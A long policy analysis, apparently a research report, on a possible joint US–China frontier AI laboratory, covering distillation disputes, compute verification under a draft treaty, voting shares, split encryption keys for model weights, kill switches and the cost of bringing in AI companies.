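China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more flexible in Chengdu, where they said they were open to acting when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

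Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies agree distillation can be legitimate. They object to its scale and to the extraction of abilities that developers had restricted. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the use of American outputs had spread from universities into industry, with encouragement from Beijing. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence that developers used fraudulent accounts or that the government knew about them. The companies that run the models can see the suspicious traffic, but they also compete with the developers they accuse. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to a new architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay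 Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. By mid-October, Washington had not listed any company for it (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that stopping distillation would mainly affect *post-training*, the later stage in which developers refine how a model does particular tasks. *Pretraining*, which builds the basic abilities, would still take enormous amounts of compute. A partner that saw only the answers from a laboratory's model could therefore improve its own models but not reproduce the original.

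The dispute would still cause trouble for a joint laboratory. Testing a model thoroughly requires asking it many questions, and a company could hardly tell from the number of questions alone whether researchers were testing its model or copying it. The founders would have to agree on who may train which models on the answers, but the two governments do not yet agree on when such training is theft.

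### How much access does the research need?

Unlike a model-building laboratory, a safety laboratory can limit copying by giving researchers only the access that their work requires. There are roughly four levels:

| Access | Research it allows | What a researcher could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers through an interface | Testing for dangerous abilities; trying to break safeguards | Answers |
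| A wider interface, with safeguards off, hidden reasoning visible and some further training on the developer's machines | Finding abilities that safeguards conceal; checking whether a little training brings out worse behaviour | More revealing answers and clues about methods |
| The weights, on the developer's machines and under supervision | Tracing how the model reaches an answer; looking for hidden goals; changing parts of the model to see what happens | Findings and whatever the researcher remembers |
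| A copy of the weights | All of the above, without the developer's permission | The model |

Supervised access to the weights would be enough for most safety research. But the developer could see what the researchers were doing and stop them, so their findings would be less independent. Researchers studying how a dangerous behaviour develops during training also need the training data, the code and earlier versions of the model, which reveal the methods that a company most wants to protect.

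Limits on access also fail sometimes. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had reached its restricted Mythos model. The claims concerned use of the model rather than theft of its weights, which would have been more damaging.

### What would a secret project look like?

The laboratory's rules determine what counts as a secret project. If the members forbid all other frontier training, any large training run elsewhere breaks the agreement. If national companies may continue to train their own models, as they could under Goldstein and Salib's plan, a large run would not by itself be evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to find out whether a government was hiding a model better than the joint one, and they can't tell that from the size of a building. A monopoly on frontier training would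 depend more on verification, but the inspectors would have a simpler job.

A serious secret project would need chips, electricity and skilled people. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, shows how the United States and China might look for all three. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt frontier development, including at a joint laboratory, at least until the danger had passed. But if the two countries ran such a laboratory, they would have to check each other in much the same way.

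The draft bans new training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared data centre.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach their limit, assuming that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic at half their rated speed. Multiplying their figures by a hundred gives the time for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which is closer to what a rival to a joint frontier laboratory would need:

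| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps very hard |

Members of a joint laboratory would thus have an easier search than the inspectors in the draft, because a secret project that rivalled the laboratory would probably need a cluster large enough for intelligence agencies to find. This advantage may not last as training methods improve. At the rate the draft cites, a four-month training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. But the joint laboratory would have better models by then, so a secret project that only matched its old ones would be less of a threat.

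The laboratory could also make a secret project easier, because a member with a copy of the joint weights could train them further instead of starting from scratch. The draft sets a limit ten times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of existing models, and inspectors would find smaller runs harder to detect.

### What verification can show today

Checks would start with chip registers. Under the draft, each government has 120 days to list the location, number and type of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible. It must update the list every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Few companies make advanced chips, so the registers could draw on their sales records, which show roughly how many chips left the factories and who first bought them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes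 around 90% of the most advanced processors. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Chinese records.

Nobody has built the shared register, and it would start out missing the many chips that smugglers have brought into China. On Epoch AI's median estimate, just 1.5% of those chips would be enough for a cluster of 10,000. Inspectors could learn little from sales records about where the chips are now, so they would have to search for the data centres directly.

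Data-centre inspection is better developed. Satellites can already find large sites by their buildings, waste heat and power lines, and domestic authorities can check electricity records. Inspectors can count the machines once they are inside. The draft also allows up to 20 *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites a year in each country, each within 24 hours.

But inspectors from one country have no right to enter the other's data centres, and the draft treaty would give them only a weak one. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the treaty's council, whose first members are the United States and China, so each government could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it.

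Monitoring what the chips do is the least mature part. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about whether a site is training a model or running a finished one. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables can in effect limit a site to running finished models. For stronger assurance, the draft requires inspectors to stay on site. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch the chips off.

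Controls built into the chips could replace some of these inspectors. A 2024 estimate was that controls able to withstand a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five years was still the best estimate. Once the controls were developed, manufacturers would have to build them into new chips, or owners would have to add them to old ones.

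Monitoring inference is even harder. A company may legitimately run a model for millions of customers, but a model good enough at AI research could also help design its successor on the same machines. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were too weak for this to matter much, but that judgement quickly became outdated.

The remaining evidence comes from tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier work. Many of their names are public. For example, the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, so American officials would notice if hardly any of them joined the laboratory, but wouldn't know what those who stayed in China were doing. The draft would let each country interview the other's researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in selected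 organisations. The two countries have no such arrangements now.

Whistleblowers could report what satellites can't detect, such as a project inside a military facility. The draft forbids retaliation against them and their families, voids confidentiality clauses that would silence them and obliges governments to offer them asylum. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no such protection. Some countries have whistleblower rules for their own companies, and the EU's AI Act extends European whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But an employee who told a foreign inspector about a classified project would risk prison in the United States or China. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a protected channel for dissent inside an American AGI project, where a representative would speak for employees to keep their names secret. That channel would report to the project's leadership,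 so it would help little if the leaders had ordered the cheating.

Even good verification only provides a warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that under an agreement where no country can switch off another's chips, a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. He also notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that left openly could expand quickly while the others were still discussing how to respond.

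### When inspection gives away secrets

The more effective inspections are at ruling out a secret project, the more they help the other country to copy, because inspectors have to look closely at machines that also do legitimate secret work. For each monitored run, the draft requires the developer to submit all its training code and data in advance. Inspectors from both countries then check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list. An inspector with enough knowledge to recognise a new training method can also learn it.

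The draft treaty tries to limit copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, and the developer's systems record what they look at. A government can't access models its own side didn't train unless the owner agrees. But another article requires the treaty's technical body to give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives that is relevant to compliance. Training code is clearly relevant, so on a literal reading the body would have to give Washington and Beijing information about each other's methods, which it is supposed to protect.

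These leaks would matter less under the draft than in a joint laboratory, because knowing how to build a stronger model loses much of its value if everybody has stopped building them. Members of a joint laboratory that still compete in commercial and military AI would have far more to lose. American and Soviet teams had a simpler task in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, because they mainly needed to know the size of each blast.

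There are several proposed ways around the conflict, but the ones closest to being ready reveal the least. Inspectors could stay outside and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also use cameras and seals, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites around the world, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Such equipment could show that nobody had moved the chips or changed the cables, but not what a model was learning.

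A more ambitious method is to rerun part of the work. The operator declares what its chips did, and the technical body repeats some of those calculations to check the results. If it did so on a sealed computer that both sides had examined, the inspectors might learn only whether the results matched, without seeing the code, but both sides would have to trust that computer. The draft lists reruns as an option but doesn't specify a procedure. No two rival governments appear to have tried reruns on a frontier model, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe research on AI verification as nascent.

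Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an American AGI project include a team to develop verification technology, some of it with foreign partners. Such work could begin before a treaty exists, and the two countries could test much of it on older models whose secrets no longer matter.

The draft also allows for lighter inspection of the most sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Neither army would accept much more than that in its own data centres. Scher and colleagues worry that members could see the different treatment as unfair. A bigger problem is that a government would probably put a secret project at one of these sites.

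## Who would hold the models and cast the deciding vote?

Even if each government were sure the other was hiding nothing, they would still have to settle who decides when their laboratory trains a model, who may release it and who keeps the weights. Goldstein and Salib propose no voting rule, but the philosopher William MacAskill proposes one in Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". He named it after Intelsat, a satellite organisation whose members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

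### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Another 10% would go to countries *in good standing*, meaning those that train no frontier models without permission and don't attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries would vote, and their votes would be weighted by equity.

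China may buy shares but isn't a founder. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with additional notes, Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in APEC.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this gives other countries real influence over a few decisions while letting Washington "call the shots day to day". Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values, when to deploy it, when to release the weights and whether to turn away a country that wants to join. The United States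 could order a training run alone, provided the run follows a general safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

The power the 52% gives depends on who buys the 23% and whether countries in good standing can vote their shares. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that are in good standing but not members may get only the profits.

| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | All nine founders | China |
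|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | 52% | 67% | 23% |
| China | No | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87% | About 1% if in good standing, otherwise none |

In the first case, the founders hold a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds of the votes they need to pass a major decision. They could pass any such decision over China's objection, but only if they stayed united. If one founder with more than a third of a percent of the votes joined China and all the countries in good standing in voting no, the decision would fail. China could not block anything alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes.

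If companies bought the 23%, the United States would have two thirds of the votes without any other country, though it would still need five other founders to agree. It would probably start with two thirds anyway, since unsold shares presumably carry no votes. Another country could bring it below two thirds by buying slightly more than one percent of the equity.

The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits the founders' vote and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could start with the power to make every major decision alone, including whom to admit, and could then reject any country whose purchase would end its control. This may be a drafting error, since the note describes itself as work in progress, but the other founders would need to correct it before signing.

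### What would China be buying?

If the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects, a 23% share would cost China $230 billion. China would get no veto for that money, though New Zealand and any three other founders could together block a major decision. China would also have to give up its own frontier training, except for runs that the organisation approved and monitored.

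The plan gives every member the right to buy frontier chips, which might matter more to Beijing than the votes. American officials would have to reverse their export controls to honour that right. The voting terms are temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. But China would then be renegotiating with a country that already controlled the AGI, so a promise of better terms later shouldn't reassure China much.

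China already dislikes the voting rules at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where the American veto is a frequent source of tension, according to the Atlantic Council. The United States can veto some decisions because they require 85% of the votes and it holds more than 15% (Atlantic Council, 2022). Here Beijing would be accepting an American share more than three times that 15% threshold.

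The United States is no more willing to be outvoted. It stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after other countries refused to weight the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). China belongs to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which does weight votes, but the United States does not. Both countries sit on the board of the fusion project ITER, where each has 9.1% of the votes and Europe has 45.6%. However, the budget, new members and changes to the agreement require unanimity. The overview is rough, and much of it comes from conversations with language models, but it is plausible that both countries accept a small vote if nobody can overrule them on important decisions.

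### An equal veto

Under an equal veto, the two governments would have to agree on every important decision. That would meet Beijing's objection, but the United States would not have the majority that Forethought considers the least Washington would accept.

The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that the more an organisation's founders differ in power, the more often its founding treaty contains vetoes and exit clauses. An adviser to the US State Department once described the right to leave as a brake on large voters, who know that smaller ones can leave. China could rely on that brake only as long as it had an alternative to membership. If the laboratory had a monopoly on frontier training, China's own developers would fall further behind every year.

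If both governments have a veto, either can force whatever outcome the rules set for a disagreement, so the founders would have to choose that outcome carefully. If every training run needs approval from both, a government whose national companies are ahead of the laboratory could hold the laboratory back and lose little by doing so. If a run continues until both agree to stop it, either government can prevent a halt for safety. The founders could require both governments to approve starting a run or releasing a model, but let either one stop a run.

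This would make the laboratory cautious, but it would also give each side leverage in other disputes. Beijing could stop a run worth billions of dollars until Washington eased its chip controls, and Washington could do the same over tariffs. The temptation would be strong while the same officials negotiate about AI and trade. The original Intelsat lowered the votes needed for some decisions after 60 days so that the Europeans couldn't block them forever. The obvious equivalent here is a time limit on each halt, but with two equal members that would only change who wins a disagreement, because the decision would go to whichever government wants to continue once the limit runs out.

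The UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes, is often deadlocked. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which delegates to bodies that decide by consensus tended to rate those bodies as worse at solving problems. A laboratory would have an advantage, though, because much of its work is routine. If the two governments agreed in advance on the tests that a model must pass, the staff could make most decisions without asking either government. Each government's veto would then matter mainly when a test gave an unclear result or someone proposed changing the project's rules.

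### Who holds the keys?

A vote against releasing a model is hard to enforce if the losing side already has the weights. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights and giving each of the nine founders part of the key, so that at least six would have to combine their parts to unlock them.

One way to do this is *Shamir's secret sharing*. For a lock that needs two keys, imagine a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. A lock that needs six keys uses a more complicated curve, which takes six points to determine.

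If there are *n* holders and the lock needs *k* keys, any *k* of them can open it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can keep it shut. So the nine founders could require six keys, and four of them could refuse. Two rivals have only two options:

| Holders | Keys needed | Who can open the lock | Who can keep it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 1 | Either alone | Only both together |
| US and China | 2 | Only both together | Either alone |
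| US, China and one neutral country | 2 | Any two | Any two |
| US, China and three neutral countries | 4 | Both rivals and two neutrals, or one rival and all three neutrals | Any two |
| Nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" | 6 | Any six | Any four |

*k* must be at least 2 so that no holder can open the lock alone, and *n* − *k* + 1 must be at least 2 so that no holder can block it alone. Meeting both conditions takes at least three holders, so the United States and China can't meet both by themselves.

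A single neutral key-holder would have the casting vote whenever the United States and China disagreed, so both would have reason to bribe, threaten or hack it. A country that depends on American chips or Chinese trade may not stay neutral for long, and few advanced economies depend on neither. Three neutral countries would be harder to corrupt, but if all three sided with one rival, they could still open the lock against the other's wishes. A government that refuses ever to be overruled will therefore insist that the lock can't open without its own key, which would bring back the veto. Neutral holders help only if both sides would rather lose an occasional decision than have the project stall.

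Goldstein and Salib want each country to have its own version of the model. If each also holds its own copy, either can use it without the other's consent. This prevents deadlock, but a joint decision not to deploy the model would depend on each country trusting the other to comply. The two would share control only over the training of the next model.

Beijing may not want locked weights. Chinese policymakers see open-weight models as a way to modernise industry and reduce the effect of American chip controls, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). If both governments had to agree to unlock the weights, Washington could stop the laboratory from ever publishing a model. Chinese companies would then have to do without frontier open models or get them from developers outside the project.

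Splitting the key also protects the model only while it is stored. The chips need the weights in usable form to train or run it, and a government that controls the building could try to copy them then. If it succeeded, it would no longer need the other parts of the key.

### Data centres and shutdown switches

Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The American share makes the plan more attractive to the US government. Power is also generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, though that comparison leaves out China. The leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down the data centres if, for example, the United States built AGI and then seized the centres.

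*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how such a switch could work. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and it took six to stop the machines, the machines would run as long as at least four countries sent messages. Cutting a cable would stop the machines, whereas it could block an ordinary shutdown order. Soldiers who wanted to keep the machines running would have to tamper with the part that checks the signatures. Chip controls that could withstand such tampering were still years away in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

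With only two countries, the choice is the same as for the weights. The machines can run as long as either country wants them to, or stop when either wants them to stop. The second option is safer here than it sounds, because a shutdown can be reversed, unlike a leak of the model. But if hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on the joint model, a government could cripple its rival's economy by not sending its approval. A hacker who blocked one country's messages could do the same.

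Forethought doubts that the United States would tolerate foreign-controlled switches on its data centres. It suggests an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy those it owns. This is easier to accept, but the threat is much weaker, because if China destroyed its half of a joint cluster, the United States would still have the other half and possibly the weights.

### Whose values would the model follow?

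Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the rules for a model's behaviour might matter more than any release date. If developers can make an AGI follow a written constitution, the board of the project that builds it has the final say over that constitution. If the AGI then improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, the board might in effect govern the world. Forethought doesn't claim this will happen, since progress could be slow or competitors could catch up. But a government that considers it possible will not let its rival decide what the constitution says.

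Its draft treaty gives one example of a rule, that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. The United States and China could probably both agree to that rule, because it protects each from an AI loyal to the other.

Goldstein and Salib propose fine-tuning separate American and Chinese versions from one base model, which would settle many disputes about what a model may say. Beijing could apply its information controls to its own version without changing what Americans read. But some rules, such as a ban on helping to attack the other country, work only if both versions follow them, and a government that can fine-tune its version can also remove such a rule. To guard against that, each government would have to let the other test its version or leave the fine-tuning to joint staff. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept joint staff, because Americans could then edit what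 a model tells Chinese citizens.

Critics of any joint project with China object more broadly that the Communist Party could use the shared model, and its share of the compute, for surveillance and censorship at home and for its army, and that it might veto protections for dissidents in the shared constitution. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. It argues that democracies are more likely to reflect and compromise, and that each member of a democratic coalition will demand safeguards against the others. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The survey measures public opinion, though, which is weak evidence of what a government would do with an AGI.

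One good reply is that leaving China out wouldn't take AI away from the Party, which can already use Chinese models about half a year behind the best. A joint laboratory would add to its power only to the extent that the joint model was better than China's own. Another is that a veto would let Beijing block rules but not impose them. An equal share of compute would be a more serious concession, because the Chinese state could use it every day without anyone's permission.

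### Does one project concentrate too much power?

A monopoly on frontier AI would be dangerous whoever ran it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a purely American project to plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power, and to set board-approved limits on how much authority AI systems may have.

Forethought admits that a central project could abuse its power, but argues that a single government or company would be worse. It reasons that going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a poor reason to tell most of humanity that its exclusion matters little. It also depends on governments acting for their citizens.

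The author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. If so, competing companies might be a better check than a board of governments.

Bostrom would keep the companies and let investors worldwide buy their shares. Rival governments could buy up to perhaps 20% each, and he calculates that ownership would be less unequal than in a project nationalised by the United States, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. But his plan also allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company in such shares and everyone else had one vote per share, a country with 20% of the company would have less than 2% of the votes. A reader commenting on the online version of *Open Global Investment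 as a Governance Model for AGI* complained that the plan would legitimise extra power for founders and early investors. Bostrom doesn't expect China to give up its own projects if it owns shares, though owning them might make it race a little less hard. He also considers the prospect of a single US–China project "quite remote".

A laboratory that includes both countries has an advantage over "Intelsat for AGI" because China could resist an American attempt to take over the project much better than eight allies with 15% of the equity could. But the two governments would not restrain each other where their interests coincide. For example, both might like to keep third countries dependent on them, or to have better tools for watching their own citizens.

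### What would everyone else get?

"Intelsat for AGI" proposes offering non-member countries cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stop training frontier models. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused, so the offer would be close to an ultimatum for most governments.

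Countries in good standing would share the 10% of equity reserved for them, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the equity, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest to get one.

Selling votes favours rich countries. Druschke and Nievas (2026) studied more than 60 international organisations and found that, relative to the size of their economies, low-income countries pay 26 times as much for a vote at the IMF as rich countries do. High-income countries hold 70% of the IMF's votes. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), where a few members hold most of the votes, money goes disproportionately to countries geopolitically aligned with them. An AI project could distribute access to its models in the same way.

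China presents its new organisation in Shanghai as an alternative. Its 29 founders include Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Its treaty commits them to "extensive consultation", China Daily reports. A council makes its decisions and can admit non-members as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organisation includes poorer countries, but it has no frontier model for them to vote on.

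A joint US–China laboratory could easily leave other countries worse off than they are now, when they can play the two suppliers off against each other or download a Chinese model and run it themselves. Having neutral countries as key-holders would give at least a few of them some influence. A promise to respect everyone's sovereignty would also be more credible if countries outside the two blocs could help stop the machines.

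## Why would the leading companies join, and what would it cost to bring them in?

Voting rules and split keys are of no use until the laboratory has a model, and for that its founders need the companies.

### What the companies have

Governments own some very secure computing sites, but none seems nearly as large as the companies' clusters. Brundage observes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that today's AI data centres are either big and insecure or small and secure. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and developers without enough chips of their own rent from them.

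The companies also employ nearly all the people who have trained a frontier model. Public bodies find it hard to hire such people, partly because their pay scales are fixed. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a Brussels think tank's plan for a European laboratory, says the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract them. It proposes that the laboratory set its own salaries.

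Each company also has its own training methods. Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, notes that what one company publishes often surprises the others, so each probably knows things that the rest don't. A laboratory would therefore have good reason to pool their methods, but each company would have good reason to refuse, because its rivals would learn what it knows.

Governments can offer companies benefits for joining, including electricity, building permits and protection against foreign spies. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth to stop the most capable states. A company may need help from its government's intelligence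 services to reach the fifth level. But an American company can ask for that help without joining an institution that includes China, and Chinese spies may well be the ones it most wants to keep out.

### Contract, shares, purchase or compulsion

How much a government would have to pay depends on what investors think the companies are worth. In late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). It had been worth $852 billion in March. Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at close to $1 trillion by June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The calculations below use $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $1 trillion for Anthropic, and both figures could already be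 too low.

| Way in | What it needs in law | What it costs | What the laboratory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A budget and export licences | The work plus a profit | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Shareholding | Authority to invest public money | About $240 billion for 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic | Some influence, but no right to the weights |
| Purchase | An act of Congress and willing sellers | About $2.4 trillion for both | Models and methods, and the staff who stay |
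| Compulsion | A statute that allows it | Little for a ban, up to the full price for a seizure | Weights and chips, but not willing staff |

Contracts are the easiest way to start involving companies. Petropoulos and colleagues would give companies part of the intellectual property in exchange for money, staff or data, and would license finished models to trusted companies that run them for customers. American developers already lend staff to their government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency in 2026 for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Chinese government would be unlikely to welcome the same people into a joint laboratory. Companies can also refuse a contract, and the more a company earns from its own models, the more a government has to offer it.

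One way to bring a company in is to buy shares in it, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. A tenth of OpenAI would cost about 16 times as much, and its directors would still owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders. Even half the shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might not give the buyer control, because a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and a special trust can choose most of Anthropic's.

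Buying both companies would cost about a third of what the US federal government spends in a year, before any premium for the sellers. Much of their computing power would not be included, because they rent it from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Google's models would be even harder to buy, because they belong to a company that also runs a search engine, a phone operating system and a cloud business.

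The merger Goldstein and Salib propose would not need cash to buy out the owners, since they could exchange their shares for shares in the joint company. But the two companies would differ greatly in value. Suppose an American developer worth $1 trillion merges with a Chinese one worth $100 billion, and each side gets half. The American investors would exchange shares worth $1 trillion for shares worth $550 billion. They would lose money unless the merger made the combined company worth at least $2 trillion or a government paid them the difference.

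Forcing the companies to join could be legally difficult and expensive. The Defense Production Act, parts of which Congress has to keep renewing, lets presidents make companies put government orders first, but it doesn't clearly let them take a company's model weights and give them to a laboratory that China co-owns. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation for any property it took.

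A ban on frontier training outside the laboratory would cost the government much less, because American courts usually don't award compensation when a regulation makes a business less valuable. Belfield proposes a milder rule that would let companies build up huge stocks of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A government could also require those companies to join a joint project. But it could not make their engineers stay, and engineers are the hardest part of a company to replace.

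### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Brundage wants companies to join willingly and gradually. His plan has four stages, which he expects to overlap:

1. Companies and governments design and build very secure chips and data centres together. They might share the power supply and the guards while each company keeps its own chips.
2. They pool safety research. Companies test each other's models, merge their safety policies into one and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
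3. They combine compute, engineers and secret methods to train AI well beyond human ability.
4. They spread the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the models and controlled access to the strongest.

The members would secure the buildings before pooling their methods, so that someone who broke in couldn't steal everything. Companies have already tried a small part of the second stage. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Both companies are American, and neither gave the other its model weights.

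Brundage gives several reasons why companies might join. They might prefer a joint project to heavy regulation or nationalisation. Nvidia might get to sell chips that export controls now block, and energy and construction companies would get work. Some executives would enjoy the prestige, and some might think joining is the right thing to do.

A company that expects little regulation won't join to avoid it, and in 2026 the White House was asking for voluntary measures. Most of the income would go to suppliers. A laboratory that gives its members a better model would also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

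Brundage now thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that deals with feasibility and fits the incentives of companies and countries. When a student at the lecture asked him why the idea was controversial, he answered that it might go against some people's interests, but he later decided that this was the wrong answer.

The two answers are closer than he suggests, since the companies' interests are part of the reason nobody has written a plan that suits them. His own plan leaves out who may sell what the laboratory invents, which is the first thing an investor would ask. He says he ran out of energy after 10,000 words and leaves the question to the reader.

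Later plans are a partial test of his claim. Petropoulos and colleagues have worked out funding, legal form and membership, and Forethought has drafted a treaty with shares and votes. The leading American developers have not moved their frontier work into either proposed institution. But neither plan includes China among the founders, so we can't tell from them whether a good plan for a US–China laboratory would succeed.

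He is more convincing on how to begin. One company would pledge 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Pledges could be set to take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that none would have to go first.

If the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute were equal in size and each gave the laboratory 3% of its share, the laboratory would have about 2% of the world's compute. Each company would have to give a sixth for the laboratory to have as much compute as each of them kept. The laboratory could probably reach the frontier with less, because it has no paying customers to serve. At some point, though, it would stop being a cheap experiment and start to threaten its sponsors. A company could then keep matching the others' pledges of chips while holding back its best methods, which are much harder to count.

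### Why CERN's budget is the wrong guide

CERN's yearly budget is roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs, or about $1.7 billion. As of first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That averages almost $2 billion a day, which is more than CERN's budget for a year.

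| | Amount | In CERN yearly budgets |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, one year | About $1.7 billion | 1 |
| European plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, three years | €30–35 billion, about $40 billion | More than 20 |
| Investment planned by the four companies for 2026 | $725 billion | About 430 |
| Anthropic's reported valuation, June 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | Almost 600 |
| Valuation OpenAI sought, September 2026 | $1.4 trillion | About 820 |

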